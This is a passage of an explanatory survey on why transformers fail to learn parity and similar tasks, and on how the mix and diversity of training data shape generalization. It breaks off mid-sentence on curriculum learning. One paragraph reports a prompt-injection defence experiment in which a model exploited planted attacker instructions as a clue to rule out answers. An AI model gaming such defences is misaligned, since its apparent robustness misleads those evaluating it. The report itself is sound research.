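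The gap in average sensitivity between parity and majority widens with input length. Parity's is $n$, while majority's grows only like $\sqrt{n}$, because flipping one bit can change the majority only when the string is nearly balanced. At 100 bits, the values are 100 and about 8.

Sensitivity limits what very shallow transformers can represent. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) proves that a one-layer transformer can only compute functions whose average sensitivity grows no faster than $\sqrt{n}$, up to logarithmic factors, so it cannot compute parity at every length. Two layers are enough under some impractical assumptions, and the paper constructs a four-layer transformer with ordinary softmax attention that computes parity. If a transformer with four or more layers fails to learn parity, the cause must therefore be in training.

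### Why sensitive solutions are isolated

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, located the obstacle in the loss landscape, meaning the loss viewed as a surface over all possible weights. Their argument has three steps:

1. Attention averages over $n$ positions, so flipping one bit typically moves the average by only about $1/n$. Parity needs the output to jump by a fixed amount at every flip.
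2. Layer normalization can amplify the small change. This operation divides a vector of activations by the spread of its entries, so a tiny spread turns small differences into large ones. Hahn and Rofin call the combined amplification over all layers the blowup.
3. A large blowup needs entries that are almost exactly equal. A small random change to the weights upsets this balance, the blowup shrinks, and the network's sensitivity collapses.

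The second step rests on the inequality

$$C \cdot \mathbb{E}[\text{Blowup}^2] \;\geq\; \frac{as_n(f)}{\sqrt{n \log n}} - \frac{H}{n},$$

where $C$ grows with the size of the weights and $H$ is the number of attention heads. For parity the right-hand side grows almost as fast as $\sqrt{n}$, so longer inputs need larger weights or a larger blowup. For majority it stays bounded.

The final theorem concerns the mean squared change in a network's output when all its weights shift by a small random amount. For a network that answers $+1$ or $-1$ on long inputs, this change is at least $as_n(f)/n$, minus a term that becomes negligible in wide networks. For parity the bound is about 1, the squared error of a network that outputs 0 for every string. However small the shift, it makes the answers useless beyond some input length. This would explain why a network can compute parity at its training lengths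 and fail on longer strings.

Hahn and Rofin tested the prediction on strings of 4 to 30 bits. The minima for parity became steadily sharper as the strings got longer. For majority and two other low-sensitivity functions, the minima were orders of magnitude flatter and changed little with length. On 25-bit parity, sharpness jumped when the loss fell to zero. These measurements cover only successful runs, 39 of them at 25 bits, so training can find a sharp minimum, even if it often doesn't.

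The same theory predicts failures to generalize. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on part of the 1,024 possible inputs to random ten-bit functions, then used the trained transformers to label the rest. The completed functions were less sensitive than the true ones, and networks fitted to them had flatter minima than networks fitted to the true functions.

Writing out intermediate steps removes the difficulty. If the network records the running parity after each bit, every step depends only on the previous result and one new bit. With these steps written out, sharpness stayed low even at around 300 bits.

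### Randomly initialized transformers

Average sensitivity leaves out how sensitivity varies from string to string. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, counted the strings on which no single flip changes the answer. They proved that a transformer with random weights, width $D$ and $L$ layers almost surely has at least

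$$N^{\frac{D-1}{2L}-5}$$

such strings at every sufficiently large length $N$. Parity has none. The weights that compute parity with a fixed margin of confidence at all lengths therefore fill zero volume, and random starting weights will almost surely miss them. A Boolean function picked at random has at least one insensitive string only about 63% of the time, so the result reflects a real bias of transformers.

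The paper calls such functions "provably unlearnable", which is stronger than the theorem supports. The theorem also covers the function that returns the first bit of the string, because flipping that bit always changes the answer. Yet Kövér and colleagues found that transformers learn this function reliably at moderate lengths. They attribute this to the theorem applying only to very long inputs. For a transformer with width 256 and four layers, the number of strings given by the formula is larger than the total number of possible strings until $N$ reaches about 207, so the formula can't explain a failure on eight bits.

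Even at long lengths, a polynomial number of strings is a tiny share of all $2^N$, so the theorem does not rule out a network that is right on almost every string. Gradient descent can also approach a set of zero volume, such as the single lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss surface. The experiments do add some support, since the bias towards low sensitivity persisted after training and the transformers trained on parity never reached the right sensitivities.

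### Why gradients reveal so little about hidden bits

In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained networks to predict the parity of an unknown subset of $d$ input bits. Each network had one hidden layer of $10d$ ReLU units, which is wide enough to represent the parity of any subset. Learning became harder as $d$ grew, and at around 30 bits the networks did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time.

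The reason is visible in the gradient. Let $p_w(x)$ be the network's output and $h(x)$ the label. For the squared loss $\tfrac12(p_w(x)-h(x))^2$, the gradient is

$$\nabla F_h(w) = \mathbb{E}_x[p_w(x)\,\nabla p_w(x)] - \mathbb{E}_x[h(x)\,\nabla p_w(x)].$$

Only the second term depends on the target, through the correlation between $h$ and $\nabla p_w$. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated, like perpendicular directions in space. There are $2^d$ of them, and $\nabla p_w$ cannot point strongly along many perpendicular directions at once. Its squared correlations with all the parities add up to at most $G^2$, a bound on its own mean squared size. Averaged over the possible targets, the squared deviation of the gradient from its mean is therefore at most

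$$\frac{G^2}{2^d}.$$

For 30 bits, the typical deviation is at most $G/2^{15}$, or about $G/33{,}000$, so the gradient is nearly the same whichever subset produced the labels. The bound holds for every architecture, so adding layers or units does not remove it.

Michael Kearns proved a related theorem in the 1990s about statistical-query algorithms, which receive estimates of averages over the data, each accurate to within some tolerance, instead of individual examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the bound for parity: such an algorithm needs exponentially many queries or exponentially small tolerance to learn arbitrary parities. The theorem applies to gradient descent on the full data because a gradient is an average. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives a recent version, which says that polynomially many approximate gradients are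 not enough to learn a parity of $k$ secret bits.

The examples can contain enough information to identify the subset despite the bound. If the labels have no errors, each example gives a linear equation, modulo 2, about which bits belong to the subset. Slightly more than $d$ random examples usually determine the answer, and a computer can solve the equations quickly. This method fails if some labels are wrong, and the Blum–Kalai–Wasserman algorithm, a standard method for noisy parity, takes subexponential time.

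In practice, training computes gradients from small batches of examples, which carry more information than averages do. According to *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026), the hardness result extends to small batches only under limits on batch size and gradient precision. The result also assumes a fixed distribution of examples, and some curricula, which vary that distribution, make parities learnable.

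Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that the bound also doesn't cover a single parity known in advance, such as the parity of all the bits, which LSTMs can learn. We therefore need another explanation for why transformers have trouble with that task, and the sensitivity argument provides one.

If the hidden subset is small, the bound is much weaker. Thirty bits have over a billion subsets but only 4,060 of size three, so the gradient can carry far more information about which one is correct. Altabaa and colleagues' transformers learned parities of a few hidden bits, but at each size from 64 bits up, at most one run in 25 succeeded.

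Training can stall near a saddle point, where the loss is level but still falls in some direction, rather than in a local minimum. Furman and colleagues studied tree tensor networks, a simplified kind of network that can represent parity but is as hard to train on it as an ordinary network. They proved that every local minimum of the loss is also a global one if the weights are as small as possible for the function they compute, so the difficulty comes from saddle points. Near a half-learned parity of $n$ bits, moving a small distance $d$ lowers the loss by at most roughly $d$ to the power $n/2$. For 30 bits, a step of 0.1 lowers it by roughly $10^{-15}$. Ordinary neural networks may behave differently, but such a flat region fits well with gradients that hardly depend on the target.

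Easier patterns in the data can also make a solution harder to find. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) reports that transformers often fail to minimize the loss on complex parity features when the data also contain such shortcuts. It attributes this failure to transformers' strong bias towards simple functions, which also helps them learn from noisy data.

### From volume to the number of examples

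Volume also affects how many examples a network needs. Consider a learner that draws random weights again and again until a draw fits all $N$ training examples. Suppose a fraction $p$ of all weight settings computes the target exactly. A wrong function that errs on a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs fits all the examples with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N \leq e^{-\varepsilon N}$, while a correct one always fits. The correct settings dominate once $e^{-\varepsilon N}$ is well below $p$, which happens when

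$$N > \frac{\ln(1/p)}{\varepsilon}.$$

A solution that occupies more of weight space therefore takes fewer examples to learn. Buzaglo and colleagues made this argument precise in 2024 for networks that contain a smaller network that solves the task.

*From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2026) applies the argument to C-RASP, the language of counting programs. A C-RASP program translates into a small transformer, which fits inside a larger one if certain weights of the larger one take fixed values. If $M$ weights must be fixed and each has $Q$ possible values, random weights match with probability at least $Q^{-M}$, so about $M \ln Q/\varepsilon$ examples suffice. For a fixed program, $M$ grows with the larger transformer's depth times its width, while its total number of weights grows with depth times width squared.

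The resulting numbers are still very large. The program for balanced brackets of one type has 7 operations and 9 variables. For a seven-layer transformer of width 256, with 8-bit weights and a 1% error rate, the formula then gives more than 90 million examples, even with an unspecified constant set to zero. This is an upper bound, so real training may need far fewer. But the bound applies to the guessing learner and not directly to gradient descent, and Rizvi-Martel and colleagues have not yet tested it experimentally. It also guarantees accuracy only on strings from the training distribution, which is weaker than length generalization. The method gives no bound for parity, which C-RASP cannot express.

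### Beyond random bit strings

These theorems differ in how far they extend to other data. Hahn and Rofin's result assumes uniformly random bits, a single output, and a transformer in which every position can attend to every other. They hypothesize, but do not prove, that transformers generalize well to the extent that real data have bounded sensitivity. Kövér and colleagues count strings, so they need no assumption about how often each string occurs, and other alphabets can be encoded in binary. Their probabilities are over the weights, which must be drawn from a uniform distribution or certain Gaussian distributions.

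The gradient argument extends furthest beyond binary inputs. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues cite an extension to continuous inputs, such as Gaussian ones, where the target is a periodic function of a weighted sum of the inputs and the weights are hidden. The argument requires a large set of possible targets that are uncorrelated under the input distribution. If each bit were 1 with a probability of 90%, parities would be correlated and the bound above would no longer apply.

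Rizvi-Martel and colleagues allow any distribution of strings and any language with a C-RASP program, but they assume an idealized learner. None of these theorems shows what gradient descent will learn from ordinary text.

### When the loss favours the wrong network

In some cases, a better search would not help. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, studied the language $a^nb^n$, whose strings are $n$ $a$s followed by $n$ $b$s. They built a small LSTM by hand that counts up at each $a$ and down at each $b$, and is correct for every $n$. They then trained LSTMs of the same size in 3,360 configurations. The best one, chosen by its loss on held-out strings, was correct up to $n = 72$, although its training strings stopped at $n = 21$. From $n = 73$ on, it began to accept strings one $b$ short. Its accuracy over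 lengths up to 1,500 was 77.3%.

Lan and colleagues then compared the two networks under several objectives. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for predicting the next symbol, penalizes low probability on the correct symbol. L1 regularization adds a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, and L2 adds one on their squared size. Minimum description length (MDL) is the number of bits needed to encode the network plus the number needed to encode the data using the network. The table gives the lowest value of each objective found near each network, using the weakest L1 and L2 penalties tested.

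| Objective (lower is better) | Hand-built network | Best trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| Cross-entropy + L1 | 250 | 16.7 |
| Cross-entropy + L2 | 37,200 | 42.3 |
| MDL | 3,920 | 5,880 |

The two networks have the same cross-entropy to three digits. A third network, trained without early stopping, reached a lower cross-entropy, 0.357, but an accuracy of only 65%. Cross-entropy can be low despite poor accuracy because a network can match accidental frequencies in a finite sample, and because errors on long strings barely affect it. The generator adds another pair of symbols with probability 0.7, so only about five strings in a trillion have $n \geq 73$.

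L1 and L2 regularization make the problem worse because they penalize large weights, and the hand-built network uses weights of 127 and more to keep its counter stable. Minimum description length (MDL) instead penalizes the length of a weight's description. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) explains that a weight of 1/10 has a short description, while the smaller weight 0.02234 has a long one because as a fraction it is 1,117/50,000.

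One weakness of the comparison, which Lan and colleagues acknowledge, is that a different perfect network might score better under L1 or L2. The penalties they tried were also strong enough to dominate the cross-entropy for both networks.

Abudy and colleagues ran a more direct test on six formal languages, starting the search at a perfect recurrent network to see whether it would stay there. They used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes and keeps the networks that score best. When it could change both weights and architecture on a language with two types of brackets, the final network's test loss was 2% above the optimum under minimum description length (MDL) and 12% to 21% above it under the other objectives. When only the weights could change, the differences were much smaller, and on $a^nb^n$ every objective ended within 0.2% of the optimum. On the three languages where the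 team could use gradient descent, it also drifted from perfect weights to worse networks, with L1, L2 or no regularization.

MDL itself does not work with gradient descent, because the length of a written fraction jumps as the weight changes, leaving no usable slope. Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) used evolutionary search instead in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*. They found small networks for $a^nb^n$ and several harder languages, and proved them correct on inputs of any length. However, Abudy and colleagues report that this search failed on brackets of two types, so a better objective can be harder to optimize.

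### Telling the failures apart

The three failures call for different remedies, and a low test score alone does not distinguish them. The following observations do:

| Observation | Diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Errors on the training examples persist, although suitable weights exist | Failure to fit |
| Training examples are correct, but new inputs are not | Failure to generalize |
| A known correct network scores no better on the training objective than the wrong one that training found | Failure of the objective |

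The first diagnosis needs a proof or a construction showing that suitable weights exist, because otherwise the architecture may be unable to represent the solution. The last two diagnoses can both apply to one network, since a faulty objective usually leads to poor generalization. If the correct network has a clearly better objective value than the trained one, the optimizer failed to find it. If the values are equal, the data and the loss don't favor either network, and the inductive bias of the architecture and optimizer determines which one training produces.

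Starting training at the correct solution is a less clear test. The weights may drift away because the objective is lower elsewhere, but too large a step can also move them out of a sharp minimum even though the objective is lower there. Comparing the objective's values before and after the drift distinguishes these cases. Both tests require a correct network, and for most tasks outside formal languages and arithmetic, nobody knows how to construct one by hand.

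## How does the training data change what a network learns to do?

When two networks score equally well on the training objective, changing the training examples can make one score better than the other, because a rule that fits one set of examples may fail on another. The experiments below vary the training data but not the architecture. In two of them, accuracy on an unchanged test rose from under 10% to nearly perfect.

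### Learning from examples in the prompt

A large language model can often learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. This ability, called in-context learning, became prominent with OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, although nobody had designed the architecture or the training objective to produce it. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) tested whether the ability comes from the transformer architecture or the training data.

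The training data came from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. Each training sequence contained eight drawings, each followed by its label (a number), and then a ninth drawing whose label the network had to predict. Every character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorize the labels in its weights or, if the character had already appeared in the sequence, look up the label there.

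Two tests distinguished these strategies. The in-context test used two characters that never occurred in training, labelled 0 and 1 at random, with four examples of each, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The in-weights test used a character from training that did not appear among the eight examples, so the network could label it only from memory of its training. Guessing would be right about once in 1,600 tries.

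The main variable was burstiness, the tendency of items to occur in clusters, as a rare name does in a news story. In a bursty sequence, the character the network had to label appeared three times among the eight examples. A second character also appeared three times, so the network could not just repeat the most common label. As the share of bursty sequences rose, networks got better at the in-context test and worse at the in-weights test. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, and then to 12,800 by rotating and flipping the drawings, had the same effect, as did using more varied drawings of each character. The more varied drawings made the training problem harder, but they hampered memorization more than they hampered looking up labels.

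In these experiments every character was equally common, and no network kept both abilities. Words in a natural language are far from equally common. Their frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the item of rank $x$ has probability

$$p(x) \propto \frac{1}{x^{\alpha}},$$

with $\alpha$ near 1. For 12,800 characters and $\alpha = 1$, the ten commonest characters make up about 29% of the data, and thousands of rare ones share most of the rest. A transformer trained on this mixture memorized the ten common characters and still learned new ones from context. With no skew it only learned from context, and with much more skew it lost that ability.

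RNNs and LSTMs of matching size never beat chance on the in-context test when trained on the same data, even after a hyperparameter search. Transformers also failed if the data lacked either burstiness or a large number of characters. In these regimes, at least, in-context learning required both the transformer architecture and data with these two properties.

Whether a network learned in context also depended on when training stopped. Chan and colleagues noticed that some networks shifted from looking up labels in the context to memorizing them. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that in-context learning often appears and then disappears while the training loss keeps falling. They observed this across a range of model sizes and datasets in which both strategies give correct predictions. The same network can therefore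 pass an in-context test early in training and fail it later.

### How many tasks a network must see

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, measured how many distinct tasks a transformer must be trained on before it can handle new ones. Each task was defined by a hidden vector $w$ of eight numbers. The network received up to 16 examples of an input $x$ and a target $y = w \cdot x + \text{noise}$, and predicted the target for each new input. The researchers drew $M$ vectors at random and used only those in training, so $M$ is the number of distinct training tasks.

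This problem is useful because mathematicians know the best strategy for each situation:

- *Recognition* assumes that the hidden vector is one of the $M$ training vectors. It averages them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples, and is optimal on the training tasks.
- *Regression* estimates the vector from the examples alone and is optimal on new tasks.

In symbols, with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the two estimates are

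$$\hat w_{\text{recognition}}=\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\,w_i,\quad p_i\propto \exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j-w_i\cdot x_j)^2\Big), \qquad \hat w_{\text{regression}}=(X^{\top}X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^{\top}y,$$

where the rows of $X$ are the example inputs and $y$ lists their targets.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer matched the recognition strategy and did poorly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards regression. The team then trained on more sequences without adding tasks. Just below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, the extra data moved the network's predictions away from regression. Above the threshold, the extra data moved them closer to it, and the network solved new tasks about as well as the optimal method.

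The training objective always favours recognition, because that strategy has the lowest possible loss on the training tasks. Above the threshold, the network generalizes because it does not fully minimize its loss. The LSTMs of Lan and colleagues showed the opposite outcome, matching accidental frequencies in their training strings.

The threshold depends on the experimental setup. For a smaller transformer, it fell between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks. A penalty on large weights lowered it, and it roughly doubled each time the length of the vectors doubled. Below the threshold, small networks approached regression early in training and then drifted back towards recognition, much like the rise and fall in Singh and colleagues' experiments. Above it, the team saw no such drift even after quadrupling the length of training, though a still longer run might show one.

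Later work has extended the idea beyond toy problems. TabPFN is a transformer that makes predictions from tabular data. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026), a review of 186 papers, attributes its inductive bias mainly to pretraining on a large distribution of synthetic tasks rather than to an architecture built for tables. With some extra preparation of the inputs, TabPFN can also forecast time series, and it competes with well-tuned networks designed for graphs.

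### Facts that a model can recite but not use

A model may store a fact and still be unable to answer a question about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. They pretrained transformers from scratch on six-sentence biographies of all the people. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half the people and tested them with questions about the other half.

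When the training data contained one biography per person, with the sentences always in the same order, the models could recite the texts almost perfectly. After fine-tuning, they correctly answered nearly all the questions they had trained on, but only 9.7% of the questions about people left out of fine-tuning. A model with 682 million weights, trained for 1,350 passes through the data, also failed under every fine-tuning setting the researchers tried.

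The researchers then changed the pretraining text and kept the architecture and training settings the same:

| Biographies of each person in pretraining | Correct answers about people without training questions |
|---|---|
| One, in a fixed sentence order | 9.7% |
| One, in a random order | 4.4% |
| The same sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five different wordings, in a fixed order | 41% |
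| Five different wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

A single random order was worse than a fixed one. In the fixed order, the birth date always came right after the name, and birth dates were the only fact models often got right (33% of the time). Shuffling the facts once removes that regularity but still shows each fact in only one position.

To find out why variety helps, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to predict the facts from the model's internal activations at different points in a biography. When the model had trained on one fixed biography per person, a classifier identified the employer only about 2% of the time until the words just before the employer's name, where accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had apparently linked the employer to all the preceding text (the birth date, city and university) and not to the person, and a question that gives only the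 person's name lacks that text. With five reworded and reordered biographies per person, the classifiers identified all six facts almost perfectly as soon as the person's name had appeared.

A model can learn to answer questions about people even if only some of them have varied biographies. The researchers added a second group of 100,000 people, the "celebrities", who had five varied biographies each, and fine-tuned the model only on questions about the celebrities. Accuracy on questions about the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their biographies had not changed. Adding general text from Wikipedia and books had no such effect. The celebrity biographies seem to have changed how the model stored facts in texts of that form.

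Models trained with a different objective, filling in masked words as Google's BERT does, mostly failed the questions even after training on varied biographies. The exceptions were questions about facts made up of a single word or of independent words, such as the day, month and year of a birth.

### A new verb in old sentences

Someone who learns the verb "to dax" can immediately understand "dax twice". *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced the SCAN test to find out whether neural networks can also combine familiar parts in new ways. SCAN has 20,910 commands, such as "jump opposite left and walk thrice", which the network must translate into sequences of actions.

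Lake and Baroni trained 180 configurations of recurrent networks. When they split the commands at random between training and testing, the best configuration got 99.8% of the unseen commands right. In a harder test, the training set contained "jump" only as a command on its own, while "walk", "run" and "look" appeared in every combination. The best configuration got 1.2% of the combined "jump" commands right. They concluded that recurrent networks fail spectacularly when a task needs systematic rules. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) reached the same conclusion after further experiments, in which better-tuned models got only 12.5% on the "jump" test.

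The test gives a network only three verbs from which to infer that all verbs behave alike. In *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022) added new verbs, such as "swim" and "clap", that follow the same grammar. They removed existing examples so that the training set did not grow. In training, "jump" still appeared only on its own, and the test stayed the same. As the number of verbs increased, the accuracy of both LSTMs and transformers rose until it was nearly perfect. With enough verbs, transformers did well on just 2,000 training examples, less than a fifth of the original number.

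The networks' internal vectors for words suggest a reason. In Lake and Baroni's network, the vectors for "run" and "look" had a cosine similarity of 0.73 (1 means the same direction), while no vector had a similarity above 0.15 with the one for "jump". Patel and colleagues found that "jump" moved nearer to the other verbs as the number of verbs grew. A network that represents "jump" like other verbs is more likely to apply the same rules to it, but this correlation does not prove that the representation is the cause.

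The distribution of examples across verbs also mattered. Models struggled to generalize from a training set in which 10% of the verbs appeared in 500 combined commands each, 30% in ten each, and the rest in only one. A verb that rarely appears in combinations seems to add little evidence about how verbs combine.

The team also pretrained a transformer on 50 verbs and then fine-tuned it on the original SCAN data. It generalized very poorly when fine-tuning could change all the weights, but nearly perfectly when fine-tuning could change only the layers that represent input words and output actions. The original data were therefore enough for a network to generalize if it had already learned the rules and fine-tuning could not overwrite them.

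Part of the early conclusion still holds. Standard networks trained on only three verbs fail a test that people pass easily, so their bias towards systematic rules is weak. Adding verbs also does not address a different SCAN test, in which commands require longer action sequences than any in training. Lake and Baroni's best accuracy on that test was 20.8%.

### Small doses of an unusual pattern

In the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary", the name that appears only once. Language models often learn to repeat earlier words before they learn when not to, so they favour "John" at first and must learn to override this copying to predict "Mary".

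In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) measured how much exposure a model needs to learn this override. They trained four versions of an eight-layer transformer on Wikipedia text, replacing a set share of the training sequences with sentences of this kind. All four started from the same weights and used the same stream of ordinary text. They then tested whether each model preferred the correct name to the repeated one, so guessing would score 50%. One test used names from the injected sentences, and the other used new names.

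| Share of injected sequences | Low point, new names | End of training, new names | End of training, familiar names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 50% throughout | 28.3% | 21.7% |
| 0.05 | 45.7% | 90.3% | 100% |
| 0.15 | 46.7% | 91.0% | 100% |
| 0.30 | No fall below the starting value | 75.7% | 100% |

Without injected sentences, the model ended far below chance, so it was following the wrong rule rather than guessing. With sentences injected at a rate of 0.05, it dropped below chance by step 2,000 of 40,000, then recovered and learned the override. This drop is small, since 45.7% on 300 test sentences is only about one and a half standard errors below 50%, and the lowest of many measurements tends to be low by luck. But the drop occurred with all three random seeds at both 0.05 and 0.15, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

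At a rate of 0.30, the model learned the familiar names perfectly but did worse on new ones. Repetition may be one reason. The injected sentences came from a fixed pool of 4,000, so higher rates repeated the same sentences more often, from about 16 times each at the lowest rate to 96 at the highest. But repetition cannot be the whole explanation, because each sentence occurred about 48 times at a rate of 0.15, which did no harm.

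A much simpler experiment shows that the mixture of examples can by itself cause accuracy to drop. Dahiya and Blondin trained tiny transformers on sequences of three symbols. In 90% to 98% of the examples, the correct answer was the last symbol. In the others, the last symbol repeated the first, and the correct answer was the middle symbol. In all ten runs, accuracy on these exceptions fell below chance during training.

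Larger models can learn the override without anyone adding sentences for it. Pythia is a family of language models whose developers released copies from many points in training. The version with 160 million weights preferred the correct name in only 31.7% of cases at step 2,000, and later reached almost 100%. Its loss on a sample of ordinary text fell steadily throughout, so the problem was not visible in the loss. At the low point, some of its attention heads were already copying the repeated name, but the head that later suppresses that name was almost inactive. Putting that head's final weights into the early model raised accuracy to 68.7%.

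The need for injected sentences is therefore specific to the small model, its training text and how long it was trained. Dahiya and Blondin also trained two small models on ordinary web text alone for up to 200,000 steps, and neither developed a strong preference for the correct name.

### Diversity, frequency and form

Adding training data does little to make up for a lack of variety. When Raventós and colleagues' network had too few tasks to learn from, extra sequences made it worse at new ones. Going through the same biographies more than a thousand times did not enable a network to use the facts in them. Training on 2,000 SCAN commands with many verbs worked better than training on 13,000 with only three.

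Large networks may need more varied training data than small ones. In the regression experiments, the task threshold rose with network size, up to a point. On SCAN, larger transformers generalized worse, and adding verbs reduced the problem. Both results fit the idea that a larger network can memorize more separate cases before a general rule becomes the easier solution. If so, a failure on a narrow dataset is weak evidence about the architecture, and enlarging the network may make the failure worse.

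How often each item should appear in the training data depends on the ability being trained. A skewed distribution let Chan and colleagues' transformers both memorize characters and learn in context, because memorizing was useful only for the common characters. On SCAN, a skewed distribution was harmful, because a verb helps only if the network sees it in several combinations.

Varying the form of training examples helps when it breaks an accidental link. Reordering a biography, for example, separates a person's employer from the birth date that used to precede it, so the name is the only reliable clue to the employer. In Omniglot, varied drawings make it harder to link a picture directly to its label. Which variation is useful therefore depends on which link will not hold in the test.

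### Did the researchers just train on the test?

If the new training data included the tested items, or a clue that works only because of how the researchers built the examples, a sceptic could fairly say that these networks improved only because the data contained the test.

Lake and Baroni added combined "jump" commands to the SCAN training set, and accuracy on the remaining ones rose to 38.3% with 8 examples, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. One objection is that these examples came from the same set of commands as the test. It does not apply to Patel and colleagues' result, because they added no combined "jump" commands.

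They also showed that a test can easily leak. When they changed the meaning of "jump" so that it produced the action WALK, which already occurred in many combinations, a transformer scored almost perfectly with the original three verbs. This explains an odd result from 2017, when networks reached 90.3% on a version of the test with "turn left" in place of "jump". The turning action also occurs in commands such as "walk left", so the networks had seen it in combinations.

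A high SCAN score can still overstate what a network has learned. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) showed that simple models can do well on SCAN without composing in any interesting way, because the test does not check whether the actions in an output depend on one another. The paper proposed the reverse task, translating actions back into commands, and models struggled with it.

The varied biographies contained no questions, so they did not expose the model to the test questions. Allen-Zhu and Li also got 86.6% accuracy from single, unvaried biographies by mixing questions about half the people into pretraining and testing the model on questions about the others. They compared this to studying for an exam, because the model first learned facts from the questions and only later connected them with the biographies.

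The regression and name experiments support narrower claims. For their new tasks, Raventós and colleagues drew new vectors from the same distribution as the training vectors, so their result does not extend to other kinds of problem. Dahiya and Blondin tested new names in the same sentence frames as the injected sentences. At a rate of 0.30, the score was perfect for familiar names but 24 points lower for new ones, so those 24 points depended on having seen the names.

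Outside such experiments, people often cannot check what a model trained on. Rezaee notes that some strong results on tables cannot be told apart from memorized benchmarks. Even developers who write the training data can misjudge what a model learns from it. *Zuse* (2026), which describes a model for making decisions in European languages, reports an attempt to train a model to ignore instructions that an attacker plants in its input. The rate at which the model followed them fell from 37.6% to 0.2%. But its accuracy was 81.7% under attack and only 75.6% without an attack. If the model were ignoring the planted instructions, they should not have raised its accuracy. Every planted instruction in the training data had named a wrong answer, so the model could use the instructions to rule answers out. In a later run, the developers let some of the instructions name the right answer, and accuracy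 under attack fell to 71.9%, below the 75.5% without an attack.

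## Does the order of the training examples matter?

Ordinary training shuffles the examples. A curriculum presents them in a chosen order, often from easy to hard, or changes their mixture during training. The claim that a curriculum can determine whether a network learns a task at all goes back to Jeffrey Elman's work in the early 1990s, when he trained a small recurrent network on artificial English. Other researchers soon disputed the claim.

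### Elman's network and the attempt to repeat the result

In *Learning and development in neural networks*, Elman (1993) trained a network to predict the next word in sentences such as "boys who chase dogs see girls". Verbs had to agree with their subjects in number, some verbs needed an object and others could not take one, and relative clauses could be nested. To predict "see" in this example, the network must remember "boys" and ignore "dogs".

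Elman's network failed even on its training sentences when it received the full language from the start. It sometimes got agreement right across a long clause but wrong between neighbouring words. Elman then split the training into five phases of 10,000 sentences each. The share of sentences with relative clauses rose by 25 percentage points per phase, from none in the first to all in the last. After this training, the network predicted well, even on new sentences. Elman reports that he repeated both results with various starting weights, architectures and learning settings.

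In another version, he kept the sentences the same and limited the network's memory instead. At first he erased its recurrent state after every third or fourth word, then lengthened the interval in stages until the network had its full memory. The network again succeeded. Elman suggested that children's limited memory may likewise help them learn language.

Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, trained networks of the same kind, with 20 runs per condition, and got the opposite result. Their networks learned well from the full language, and starting with simple sentences never led to lower error in the main experiments. The two set-ups differed in several ways:

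| | Elman | Rohde and Plaut |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Agreement and verb types | The same, plus (in most versions) limits on meaning, such as that only dogs bark |
| Starting weights | Between −0.001 and 0.001 | Between −1 and 1 |
| Learning rate | 0.1, later 0.06 | 0.004, later 0.0003 |
| Momentum (carrying over part of the previous step) | None | 0.9 |
| Loss | Squared error | Divergence, which compares probabilities |

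The limits on meaning cannot explain the disagreement, because starting small was especially harmful in the one version without them. Rohde and Plaut also removed every known difference from Elman's grammar and switched to settings like his. Starting with the full language still did better, with a squared error of 0.088 against 0.107 for starting small. But both errors are more than 20 times the 0.0042 that the networks reached with Rohde and Plaut's own settings, so Elman's original failure seems to have come from his settings. His success when starting with simple sentences remains unexplained, because Rohde and Plaut could not reproduce it even with settings like his.

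They argue that recurrent networks learn short-range patterns first without any help, and that starting with simple sentences leads to representations that the network must later rework. They found one exception, which was that starting small helped when every sentence was complex and the embedded clause had no connection with the main clause, not even in number. Nothing in such a clause helps the network link the parts of the main clause on either side of it. Rohde and Plaut (1999), in *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence*, later reported that restricting memory was also unnecessary, and that both restrictions hindered learning as the languages became more like English.

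### Curriculum learning as a general method

Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009), in *Curriculum Learning*, turned the idea into a general method. Let $P(z)$ be the distribution of examples that the network should finally handle. At stage $\lambda$, which runs from 0 to 1, training draws examples from

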